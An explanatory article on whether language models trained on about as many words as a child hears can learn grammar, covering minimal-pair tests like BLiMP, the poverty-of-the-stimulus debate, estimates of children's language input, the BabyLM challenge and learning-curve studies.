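# Can language models acquire language from as much text as a child hears?

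## Language models, children's learning, and the argument about innate grammar

Children speak their first language fluently by about the age of five, after hearing roughly tens of millions of words. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train on trillions. Engineers want to know whether models can learn from far less text, because training on trillions of words is very expensive. Linguists have argued since the 1960s over whether children could work out a grammar from what they hear or whether part of it must be inborn. Training a model on only about as many words as a child hears seems to offer a way to test this. Since about 2021, researchers have trained models from scratch on 1 million to 100 million words and measured how much of a language they learn.

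### How a language model learns

A language model gives a probability to any string of words. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; English text has roughly four tokens for every three words. Most models in this research are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with a weighted mixture of other tokens' lists, and the network computes new weights for every sentence. This lets the word "cats" affect the prediction of a verb ten words later. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

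Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, starts with random values for the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The model receives a stretch of text, with no nouns labeled and no sentences marked right or wrong, and gives probabilities for a missing token. The training program compares these with the actual token. The error is the token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6, and one predicted with certainty has a surprisal of 0. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the surprisal and moves on to more text.

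Models trained on little text usually go through it several times, and each complete run is called a pass, or epoch. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, found between 3 and 10 passes in the studies they reviewed. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words is exposed to a billion words, whereas a child hears each utterance once. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition for models trained on small amounts of text, have defended repeated passes by arguing that people can go back to their memories of what they heard and learn from them again. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a substantial assumption about how children learn, and that the organisers give no evidence for it.

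Models also differ in which tokens they predict. A causal model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, predicts each token from the ones before it, and can write text by adding one token after another. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, fills in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Masked models tend to score higher on grammar tests when trained on small amounts of text, but Bazin and colleagues doubt that they are good stand-ins for a child, who has to learn to produce sentences as well as judge them. They also note that the surprisal values of causal models predict how long people take to read each word.

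### Testing grammar without asking questions

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a poor way to test its knowledge of grammar. A small model fresh from pre-training has only learned to predict text and has had no practice answering questions. Even for larger models, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), the method mixes up knowing grammar with being able to answer questions about it. They imagine a model that knows sentence structure but would fail the test because it has never seen the word "grammatical".

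Researchers instead write a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and check which one the model gives a higher probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the most widely used test of this kind, pairs "The cats annoy Tim" with the unacceptable "The cats annoys Tim". The log-probabilities below are invented. Each is the logarithm of the probability that a causal model gives a token based on the tokens before it, which is the negative of the token's surprisal.

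| Token | "The cats annoy Tim." | "The cats annoys Tim." |
|---|---|---|
| The | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| cats | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| annoy / annoys | −8.0 | −11.0 |
| Tim | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| . | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sum | −26.0 | −28.8 |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sums give the log-probabilities of the whole sentences. The acceptable sentence's log-probability is 2.8 higher, which makes the sentence about 16 times as probable, so the model passes. It would also pass with a margin of 0.01, because the size of the margin doesn't affect the score. The sums include the word "Tim", although here it slightly favours the unacceptable sentence. Warstadt and colleagues also tried scoring only the word that determines which sentence is acceptable, and got broadly similar results overall, with some differences on particular constructions.

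Masked models do not process text from left to right, so their sentence scores use a different sum. The usual method is to hide each token in turn, compute its log-probability given all the others, and add up the results. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) illustrates this with the pair "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", using hypothetical average scores of −0.8 and −6.0. A model with these scores would be correct, because the grammatical sentence has the higher score.

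BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and guessing would score 50%. Individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and the majority choice of 20 people matched it 96.4% of the time. A simple model that only counts sequences of up to five words in 3.1 billion tokens of news text scored 61.2%, so local word patterns alone do not raise a model's score far above guessing.

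Chomsky (1965), the linguist whose work set off much of this debate, thought that probability was not a legitimate guide to grammar. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* he called the probability of a sentence a useless notion, because nearly all perfectly good sentences have probabilities indistinguishable from zero. His best-known example, which predates the book, is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence was very improbable when he coined it, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical. He had in mind probabilities that come from counting how often sentences occur. A language model avoids this problem because it gives different probabilities to sentences that have never occurred, but a sentence can still be improbable merely because few people would want to say it.

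Hu and colleagues answer this with a simple model of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message, with probability P(m), and either puts it into words correctly or makes an error, with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors at each step, then:

- the grammatical sentence has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε);
- a version with one particular error has a probability of about P(m) × ε(1 − ε)/K.

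Dividing the probability of the grammatical sentence by that of the ungrammatical one leaves K/ε, because the probability of the message cancels out if both sentences express the same message. Since ε is small, the grammatical sentence should then be more probable whatever the message is. But GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the faulty "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. These two strings express different messages, so comparing them mostly measures how likely each message is.

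Critics have turned this dependence on pairs into an objection. Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from them. If probability really tracked grammar, they say, one cut-off should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that no such cut-off should exist even for a model with a perfect grammar, because unusual messages drag down good sentences. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese bear this out. That reply seems right to me as far as it goes

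A defense of the minimal-pair method leaves open the quality of any particular set of pairs. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that they often lack structural variety and make little sense. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the templates occasionally produce sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in such a pair are equally odd.

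### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguists' side of the question goes back to the same 1965 book, where Chomsky argued that children's data are too poor for them to learn much of a language's structure without some prior knowledge of its general form. He pointed to the "degenerate quality and narrowly limited extent" of what they hear, and to how similar the resulting grammars are across people of very different intelligence and motivation. Thomas (2002), in *Development of the concept of "the poverty of the stimulus"*, traces the argument's name to Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* (1980), which describes language as growing in the mind along an inborn course that experience triggers and partly shapes.

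The standard example is the yes/no question. From "The man will leave", English speakers form "Will the man leave?" by moving the auxiliary verb "will" to the front. A child who hears many such questions could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results only when another auxiliary comes before the main clause's auxiliary, as in "The man who did read the book will leave". Moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct "Will the man who did read the book leave?"

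Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, lay the argument out in five steps. Applied to questions, it runs:

1. A child learning English has to arrive at the main-clause rule, out of several rules that fit simple questions equally well.
2. What the child hears is limited and sometimes faulty, and the sentences that would rule out "move the first auxiliary" are very rare.
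3. Children arrive at the main-clause rule anyway. In experiments that Crain and Nakayama published in 1987, children aged four years and seven months or older applied it consistently.
4. It is hard to see how a learner with only general-purpose ways of generalising could reliably pick this rule on such input.
5. Children must therefore bring to the task some bias that is specific to language, such as an expectation that rules refer to clauses and phrases and ignore the bare order of words.

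People who accept the conclusion are called nativists. Empiricists hold that the input is rich enough for children to learn grammar using general abilities, such as tracking which words occur together and working out what speakers intend. Empiricists do not have to believe that the mind starts out blank, because any learner needs some basis for generalizing beyond the examples it has met. Lasnik and Lidz (2016) present the whole argument as a case of the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction. Nativists and empiricists disagree about whether part of the basis for generalizing is specific to language.

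Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, accept that the reasoning is valid but dispute the premise that children learn things for which they lack the crucial evidence. If children learn purely from data, they cannot learn such things, so the case for innate knowledge depends on showing that they do. To show this, linguists would have to state exactly what children know, identify the sentences that would teach it, show that a learner from data could not do without those sentences, and show that children know the rule without having heard them. In Pullum and Scholz's view, linguists had not done this. Chomsky had said that a person might go through much or all of life without meeting the decisive kind of question. Pullum and Scholz found one within the first fifteen questions in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. They also found "Where's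 the other dolly that was in here?" in recordings of adults talking to Nina, a girl just over two years old.

Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. A child in a family on welfare, who hears the least speech in the study they used, would hear about 10 million words by age three. At four words each, that is 2.5 million utterances, and about 30% of them, or 750,000, are questions. If 1% of those are decisive, the child has heard 7,500. The 1% is the weakest figure, since it rests on quick searches of a few collections that include newspapers and scripts. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that showing the evidence exists does not show there is enough of it, and put the decisive sentences at under 0.1% of speech to children. Pullum and Scholz's figures imply about 0.3% of utterances, and Yang and colleagues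 count 0.22%. Neither side could say in 2002 how many examples a learner without innate grammar would need, and that question matters more than the differences between these estimates.

The learner may not need those examples at all. Sentences that themselves show a rule are direct evidence for it, while sentences that show only related patterns are indirect evidence. A child who has often heard long subjects such as "the man who did read the book" in places where "he" could stand has some reason to treat them as single units, and so to ignore the auxiliary inside them when forming a question. Pullum and Scholz granted for the sake of argument that direct evidence was necessary. Direct evidence may also be less decisive than it looks, because hearing "Will the man who did read the book leave?" shows that the main-clause rule is allowed but does not show that moving the first auxiliary is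 forbidden.

Language models make it possible to test this argument with measurements. Chomsky treated the choice between the two views as a factual one, and proposed two tests for any theory of learning: whether it could yield the right kind of grammar at all, and whether it could do so within the time and data a child has. He thought the empiricist theories of his day failed the first test, so the second hardly came up. Models trained on trillions of words have made the first test look much easier to pass, and experiments with child-scale text address the second. A transformer is biased towards some generalisations over others, but nobody built rules of grammar into it. If it learned the main-clause rule from a child's input, that would show that the rule can be learned without innate grammar. Failure would prove less, because some other general learner might succeed. Models trained on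 child-scale text have mostly done poorly on question formation.

### Three meanings of "acquiring language"

Forming yes/no questions is a matter of grammar, and most experiments with small models also test grammar. They measure acquisition by whether a model gives grammatical sentences higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Even this test can overstate what a model has learned. Warstadt and colleagues found that their models learned only half of a rule about questions and related clauses. The models rejected sentences that lacked a necessary gap, but accepted sentences with a gap where none belongs. Testing only the first half would have suggested that the models had learned the whole rule.

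Learning words and their meanings is separate from learning grammar. A model can pass the pair about the cats and Tim without linking the word "cats" to the animals, because it is trained only on text. Researchers who compare the vocabularies of models and children usually track how quickly a model's surprisal at a word falls during training. That measures how well the model predicts where the word tends to occur. It doesn't test whether the model can match the word to what it names, as a two-year-old does by pointing at the right animal.

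Children also learn to use language with other people, which includes taking turns, asking for things, and working out what someone means when the words alone don't make it clear. Minimal pairs like BLiMP's barely test these skills, so a model could do well on all 67,000 pairs in BLiMP and still be unable to hold a conversation. Bazin and colleagues cite separate work on these skills, including a 2025 study by Askari and colleagues that tested small models on the conversational norms described by the philosopher Paul Grice, such as being truthful and relevant.

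## How many words children hear and how many models read

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording parts of their days, counting the words and extrapolating. Their totals for the first five years range from about 6 million to about 60 million words. Developers know how much text their models read, though many companies keep the number secret.

### Recording children's days

Many estimates still rest on a 1995 study by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded 42 American families for an hour each month. Parents in professional jobs addressed 487 utterances an hour to their children. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) multiplies that rate by the hours children are awake at each age, which gives about 10 million utterances by the fifth birthday.

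Converting utterances to words also requires an assumption about how long utterances are. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dupoux, 2016) uses Hart and Risley's averages of 4.43 words per utterance in wealthier families and 3.47 in poorer ones. At 4.43 words per utterance, 10 million utterances come to about 45 million words. The paper also assumes that infants are awake for nine hours a day. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) assumes twelve, which alone raises the total by a third.

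Researchers have since automated much of the counting. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), whose figures BabyLM uses, gave 329 families around Denver a small recorder that fits in a child's front pocket and runs for twelve hours. Software sorts the sound into categories such as adult men, adult women, the child wearing the recorder, television and silence. It then uses the consonants and vowels in clear adult speech to estimate how many words the adults said, without recognising the words themselves. Compared with human transcripts of 70 hours of recordings, the estimates were 2% low on average. The families averaged a little under 13,000 adult words a day. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, round this to 13,000 and calculate a total of 19 million words in the first four years. A fifth year would bring the total to about 24 million.

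Frank's estimate from transcripts is higher than the estimate from the Denver recorders, even though it counts only speech addressed to the child. The recorders picked up any adult within about ten feet, including adults talking to each other. Frank pools Hart and Risley's transcripts with those of a later study and gets an average of 1,537 words an hour, or about 18,000 a day. Hart and Risley's visits probably explain much of the excess. They tended to fall in the early evening, when families talk a lot, and people may talk more with an observer in the room. Extrapolating from those hours to a whole day inflates the total.

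Families also differ in how much they talk to children. In Frank's pooled data, a child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as many words as the average child, and a child one standard deviation below hears 1.71 times fewer, so two ordinary children can differ threefold. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) therefore gives a rough range, from 100,000 words a month for children who hear little talk to 1 million for those who hear the most, or 6 million to 60 million words by age five. Yang and colleagues put the corresponding range at 15 to 55 million from Hart and Risley's work and 10 to 35 million from the Denver recordings. For older children, *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) uses estimates of 600 words an hour over an eight-hour day and 1,800 over a twelve-hour day, which come to about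 32 million and 142 million words by age 18.

The BabyLM organisers based their limit on the Denver data. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, start from 2 to 7 million words a year, multiply by 12 to reach the start of adolescence, and round the resulting 24 to 84 million up to 100 million. This limit is generous, at about four times what the average Denver child would hear by age five, when children already speak fluently. The organisers estimate that their smaller limit of 10 million words corresponds to the first two to five years.

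The densest recordings so far come from *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* at Princeton (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026), which put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 homes and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for a median of 944 days. Software looked for the infant on video and transcribed the speech in the room where the infant seemed to be. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports transcripts of 6 million to 27 million words per child for the eight children analysed so far. The largest transcript works out at about 27,000 words a day, twice the Denver average.

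These figures need far less extrapolation, but they also have errors. Word counts by software and by people correlated at 0.84 in the samples the team checked, which is good but not exact. About a quarter of the minutes that the software marked as containing both the infant and speech lacked at least one of them. The cameras also missed everything the children heard outside the home.

### Overheard speech, other cultures and books

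Estimates of how much a child hears depend heavily on whether they count overheard speech. Dupoux assumed that speech addressed to children makes up 62% to 64% of what they hear. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* compared children in several societies and found, in every group, more speech between adults than speech to the child being recorded. Frank's figure of 18,000 words a day addressed to the child would imply a total of about 28,000 to 29,000 under Dupoux's assumption, and more than 36,000 if those words made up less than half of the total.

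As the children in that comparison grew, the amount of speech addressed to them stayed roughly stable, while talk between the adults around them declined. Frank likewise found no significant change in adult words per hour between 8 and 36 months in four sets of recordings. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for toddlers, but a less reasonable one for a ten-year-old who spends the day at school.

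The amount of speech children hear varies more between cultures than between age groups. The cross-linguistic paper cites work among Tseltal Maya families in Mexico and on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, where people don't often speak directly to young children. It also cites a review that found lower rates of child-directed speech in rural than in urban societies. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues put the variation across cultures and social groups at a factor of ten or more.

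Evidence on social class within a society is mixed. In Denver, children of mothers with college degrees heard about 3,000 more words a day than other children did, but the three groups whose mothers had less education hardly differed. In *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, Bergelson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of recordings and found that mothers' education did not explain how much adult talk children heard.

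Reading can add many more words, but mostly after early childhood. Frank (2023) imagines someone who reads two or three 100,000-word books a week. That adds about 10 million words a year, nearly as much as his highest estimate for speech, and could bring the total from speech and reading to 400 million words by age 20. Someone who does not read and hears as little speech as his lowest estimate would reach fewer than 30 million by the same age. Children become fluent by about five, too early for their own reading to explain it. Parents do read aloud to much younger children, though, and Bazin and colleagues note that the sentences in those books can be richer in vocabulary and syntax than conversation.

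### What models read, in years of listening

Developers measure training text in tokens. Frank (2023) gives about 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, 1 trillion for DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, and a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for an unnamed commercial model. At four tokens for every three words, these come to 375 billion, 750 billion and 2.7 trillion words. Google's 2018 model BERT trained on a little over 3 billion words, which was already small by 2023 standards. In August 2026, Frank wrote that even open-source models routinely train on trillions of words.

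The table gives these amounts in years of listening. A child hears 12 million words a year at 1 million a month, about 4.7 million at 13,000 a day, and 1.2 million at 100,000 a month.

| Text | Words | At 1 million a month | At 13,000 a day | At 100,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, smaller limit | 10 million | 10 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| BabyLM, larger limit | 100 million | 8 years | 21 years | 83 years |
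| BERT | 3 billion | 250 years | 630 years | 2,500 years |
| GPT-3 | 375 billion | 31,000 years | 79,000 years | 313,000 years |
| Chinchilla | 750 billion | 63,000 years | 158,000 years | 625,000 years |
| Leaked commercial model | 2.7 trillion | 225,000 years | 569,000 years | 2.3 million years |

At the 100-million-word limit, the uncertainty about how many words children hear matters. A child in a talkative home hears that many in the first eight years, while in a quiet home it would take a whole lifetime. The uncertainty hardly matters for the largest models, which read far more words than children hear on any estimate. Frank (2023) estimates that large models get up to 100,000 times as many words as children, and at least 1,000 times as many as even the most literate adults. He counts each token as a word, which overstates the models' total by a third, but this makes little difference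 at this scale.

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics estimates in *Brains over Bots* (2025) that a person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate, but it doesn't show its calculation. At 13,000 words a day, 92,000 years of listening comes to about 437 billion words, or some 580 billion tokens, which is close to Frank's figure for GPT-3. The estimate therefore fits a model from 2020 but is several times too low for one trained on trillions of words. It also measures how long the text would take to hear, not how much text a model needs to learn a language.

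### Problems with counting words

The size of a training text does not show how often the model reads it. Ten passes over a text at BabyLM's larger limit give a model a billion words, which would take a child hearing 13,000 words a day 211 years to hear. At first the organisers did not count repeats against the limit, though later editions cap the number of passes at ten. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues defended allowing unlimited repeats by citing research on how people replay memories, but they conceded that people probably do not go through language in anything like full passes. They added that repetition is very useful for the way neural networks learn. Bazin and colleagues doubt the appeal to memory and also object that the input a model gets from several passes is more structured than a child's.

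Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues trained a network on speech from one child's home in the Princeton recordings, one day at a time and in the original order. At the end of each day, the network went back over samples of earlier speech, mostly from recent days. It struggled to learn words with one to five exposures in total, but with 25 to 30 it learned them at about the pace the child's parents reported. The child, whom the team calls Coral, heard about 10 million words a year, so 25 to 30 exposures came to 250 to 300 million words a year.

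Replay of this kind looks more like human memory than shuffled passes over a whole childhood's speech do, which helps the organisers' case. But the experiment shows how much replay the network needs. For a child to get the same benefit, memory would have to replay the equivalent of each day's speech about two dozen times. The team also adjusted the amount of replay separately for each child, so the close match in vocabulary doesn't show how much children actually rehearse.

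The same experiment shows how much an error in the word count could matter. With all the recorded speech, the network learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard vocabulary checklist by the equivalent of 24 months. With 30% of the speech it learned 80 of them, and with 10% it learned none. Children at the bottom of Frank's range hear a tenth as much speech as those at the top, and they still learn to talk.

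A model reading text also has less trouble finding words than a child does, because spelling and spaces show where each word begins and ends. A child has to pick words out of a continuous stream of sound, often over background noise. Even adults find this hard. When two people transcribed the same Princeton recordings, the differences between their transcripts amounted to 49% of the words. Even Coral's network had an easier task than Coral, because the team gave it clean speech that a computer voice had generated from the transcripts. But speech has pauses and changes in pitch that a transcript loses, and these may help a child find where phrases begin and end.

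Word counts leave out everything else a child sees, hears and touches, and one response to the comparison is that this other input makes the child's total very large. The download for the first BabyLM competition, which includes both training and test texts, takes up about 700 megabytes, as much as a heavily compressed two-hour film. At the same number of bytes per word, GPT-3's 375 billion words of training text take up about 2 terabytes, or fewer than 6,000 hours of such film. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day reaches that many waking hours by about 16 months, so by this rough measure a toddler has had more data than GPT-3.

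Yang and colleagues defend training models on text alone by pointing out that blind children learn to talk. Most of the bytes in the calculation come from sight, so the amount of visual data cannot be what makes up for the smaller number of words children hear. But blind children still handle objects, hear where sounds come from and talk with people about what is going on around them, so their case leaves open whether children need some experience beyond words, even if they don't need much of it.

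### Why children might need fewer words

Part of the gap may come from how researchers test children and models. Frank (2023) points out that language models are often tested on complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks and a lot of help. He expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests that models take, after hearing and reading far fewer words than models do. He proposes three explanations, and more than one could be right.

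**Prior knowledge.** Evolution may have prepared children's minds before they hear a word. Some psychologists hold that infants start with a basic grasp of objects, agents and events. Others think the structure of the brain leads infants to form these ideas quickly. In either case, children would not need language to learn some things that a text-trained model can learn only from language. This claim is broader than the nativist claim about grammar, since a child could be born expecting objects to persist but with no expectations about auxiliary verbs.

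A child who hears "dog" while looking at a dog can connect the word to what they see, whereas a text-trained model has to infer its meaning from other words. Children also seek out sensory evidence. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute describes them crawling towards new toys, exploring objects with their hands and mouths, and pointing at what interests them. This evidence helps explain vocabulary learning more than grammar learning, because a child's surroundings don't show which auxiliary verb to move to the front of a question.

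**Social interaction.** Children may need fewer words because much of what they hear comes in conversations they take part in, and adults simplify some of it for them. A model in pre-training reads text written for other people and cannot ask about it or influence what comes next. Frank supports the idea by noting that further training on human feedback probably explains why products like ChatGPT respond so well in conversation. This is weak evidence that interaction reduces the amount of text needed, since those models had read hundreds of billions of words before the feedback began. Societies where adults seldom address young children are a better test, but researchers do not yet know how hearing less directed speech affects how children learn. Testing the idea on models is also difficult because little transcribed speech to children is available. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues could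 find fewer than 10 million words of it when they assembled the first BabyLM texts.

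## What the same model learns as its text grows from one million to a billion words

Large models read far more words than children hear, but they may need much of that text for abilities other than grammar. To find out, researchers train the same kind of model on different amounts of text and plot its scores on several tests against the number of words. These learning curves indicate which abilities a model has after 10 million to 100 million words, roughly what a child or adolescent hears, and which need more text.

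### Grammar, meaning and facts

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, plotted the learning curves that much later work builds on. They tested twelve models that their group at New York University had trained on English Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The models use the design of RoBERTa, a masked model that Facebook released in 2019 as a better-trained version of BERT. They also tested RoBERTa itself, which was trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies with random parameters.

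A large network can memorise a short text instead of learning from it, so the group tried several network sizes and training lengths for each amount of text. It trained 25 models on each of the three smaller amounts and 10 on the largest, and for each amount kept the three that best predicted unseen text. The twelve models kept therefore differ in more than their text, and each point on the curves is close to the best the group could get from this design with that much text.

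Zhang and colleagues first looked for grammatical information inside the models. They froze each model, took the lists of numbers it computes for the words in a sentence, and trained a small classifier to work out from those numbers such things as a word's part of speech, where a phrase begins and ends, or who did what to whom. The untrained copies provided a baseline, because a classifier can learn something even from random numbers. To each set of scores the team fitted a curve:

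P(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · e^(−α·n^β)

Here n is the number of words, P₀ is the score without any training, P∞ is the ceiling the curve approaches, and α and β set where and how steeply the curve rises. On average, the fitted curve covers 90% of the distance from P₀ to P∞ with fewer than 20 million words. Scores on tasks about sentence structure reach that point at about 10 million, while scores on tasks about meaning still improve slightly after 100 million. Performance on one task, which requires common sense to decide whom a pronoun refers to, improves only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, though its data set is small and its results are noisy.

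BLiMP, the test of minimal pairs, gives more detailed results. The table shows the percentage correct at each amount of text, averaged over the three models.

| Area of grammar | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner and noun ("this cat", "these cats") | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
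| Subject and verb | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Gaps in questions and relative clauses | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Islands | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

Trained on 1 million words, the models do no better overall than the program that counts sequences of up to five words. They gain 20 points by 100 million words and only 7 more from the next 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of grammar largely levels off between 10 million and 100 million words.

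That conclusion fits some rows much better than others. The models have nearly finished learning to match "this" or "these" to a noun by 10 million words. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of, which is why "What did you hear the rumour that Ann bought?" sounds wrong. The models gain 13 points on islands up to 100 million words and 19 points after that. The paper reports that 90% of the possible improvement on islands and gaps happens between 1 million and 100 million words, but its own scores don't support this. The models never master quantifiers, for example that "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine but "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd.

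Models need more text to learn facts about the world than to learn most grammar. Zhang and colleagues had the models fill in blanks in factual statements, such as where a person was born, and most of the scores rise fastest after 100 million words. They also fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples, for five tasks that include answering yes/no questions about a passage. Most of these scores rise fastest beyond 1 billion words, and at most one of the five shows signs of levelling off at 30 billion. The team could not fully explain this late improvement. Factual knowledge is a possible cause, but improvement on the factual statements slows between 1 billion and 30 billion words, while improvement on the fine-tuned tasks does not.

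Other researchers have found the same split with other tests. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) compared the same twelve models on six sets of grammar tests. On three of them, the models trained on less text did at least as well as those trained on more. The models trained on more text generally did better on practical tasks.

At the low end, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained GPT-2 models on transcripts of speech recorded by children's head-mounted cameras in 20 English-speaking families. Training on all the transcripts together (2.8 million tokens) instead of one family's (142,000 on average) raised the score on minimal pairs with a child's vocabulary from 55% to 67%. The correlation between the models' and people's judgments of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.15. On a test of basic world knowledge, the models stayed at chance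 (50%).

*BLiMP-RO* (2026) found that GPT-2 also improved in every area of Romanian grammar as its training text grew from 1 million to 10 million words. The largest gains, of 17 to 18 points, were in negation and in sentences that leave out the subject.

Even within a single construction, models can learn form long before meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) examined phrases like "let alone", as in "He can't walk, let alone run". Models learn where such phrases can appear about as early as they learn the grammar in BLiMP. They learn much later that the example only makes sense if running is harder than walking, and models trained on BabyLM amounts of text did no better than chance on this.

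### Knowing a rule and preferring it

A model can represent a grammatical property and still not use it when it generalises. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) to test for this in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned models to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fit two rules equally well.

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues illustrate the idea with "The big dog barked", labelled 1, and "A dog barked", labelled 0. Two rules fit these labels: a grammatical rule, that the sentence contains an adjective, and a surface rule, that it contains the word "the". The model then labels new sentences for which the rules give different labels. If it labels "A big dog barked" 1 and "The dog barked" 0, it has adopted the grammatical rule. The opposite labels mean that it has adopted the surface rule. A child who has heard only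 simple yes/no questions also has evidence that fits both kinds of rule.

The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the labels the grammatical rule gives. It runs from 1, when the model always follows the grammatical rule, to −1, when it always follows the surface rule. MSGS pairs each of four grammatical properties with each of five surface properties, such as a sentence's length or whether it is in title case, to make 20 tasks. Training and test sentences come from different templates, so a model cannot succeed by memorising a template.

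Before testing preferences, the team checked that the models could detect each property by fine-tuning them on examples that fit only one rule. Nearly all the models did this almost perfectly, even those trained on 1 million words. The exceptions were detecting adjectives and telling "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep", where models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly. The analysis excluded models from the tasks where they had failed this check, so the models that preferred the surface rule could also detect the grammatical one.

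On the ambiguous examples, all the models trained on 1 billion words or less mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words, adopted the grammatical rule with some regularity, and even RoBERTa often chose the surface rule.

The team then measured how firmly the models held to the surface rule by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Models pre-trained on 1 billion words began to favor the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples supported it. Models pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pre-trained on 1 million words never fully switched. On one task, ten sentences in a training set of 10,000 (0.1%) were enough for RoBERTa to favor the grammatical rule.

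The decisive yes/no questions are also rare in speech to children, and by Legate and Yang's estimate even rarer than the smallest of these additions. The cases differ because a child gets no labels and hears those questions among millions of other sentences. But the results show that a model's preference can depend on very few examples, and that pre-training changes how many it needs.

The results also depend on which surface rule competes with the grammatical one. Most models ignored sentence length without any help, but they strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters. A child listening to speech never encounters capital letters, so the average over all 20 tasks probably makes the models look less like children than they are.

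### Testing models partway through training

The curves so far compare separate models. Researchers can also save copies of one model, known as checkpoints, as it trains. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants had to save a checkpoint after every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to 1 billion. These figures count repeated passes, so a model with a 10-million-word text trained on no new text after the first 10 million words.

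BLiMP scores rose with exposure for all the models, but scores on the past tense of invented verbs did not improve for the first 10 to 50 million words. After that they rose fairly steadily. This test measures how closely a model's probabilities for possible past tenses of a verb such as "veed" ("veeded", "ved" or "vode") match people's preferences. The organisers suggest that the models may have been moving from memorised or over-extended patterns to a real generalisation, but they have not tested this.

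The other tests gave less regular results. One checks whether a model can keep track of what is in each of several numbered boxes as objects are moved in and out. In the 100-million-word track, scores on this test started high, fell and then recovered. Neither the match between surprisal and people's reading times nor scores on a test of turning invented adjectives into nouns were strongly related to how much text the models had seen. World-knowledge scores generally rose, but only to a few points above chance. The curves average over models with different designs and training methods, so a dip or a flat stretch could partly reflect which models entered.

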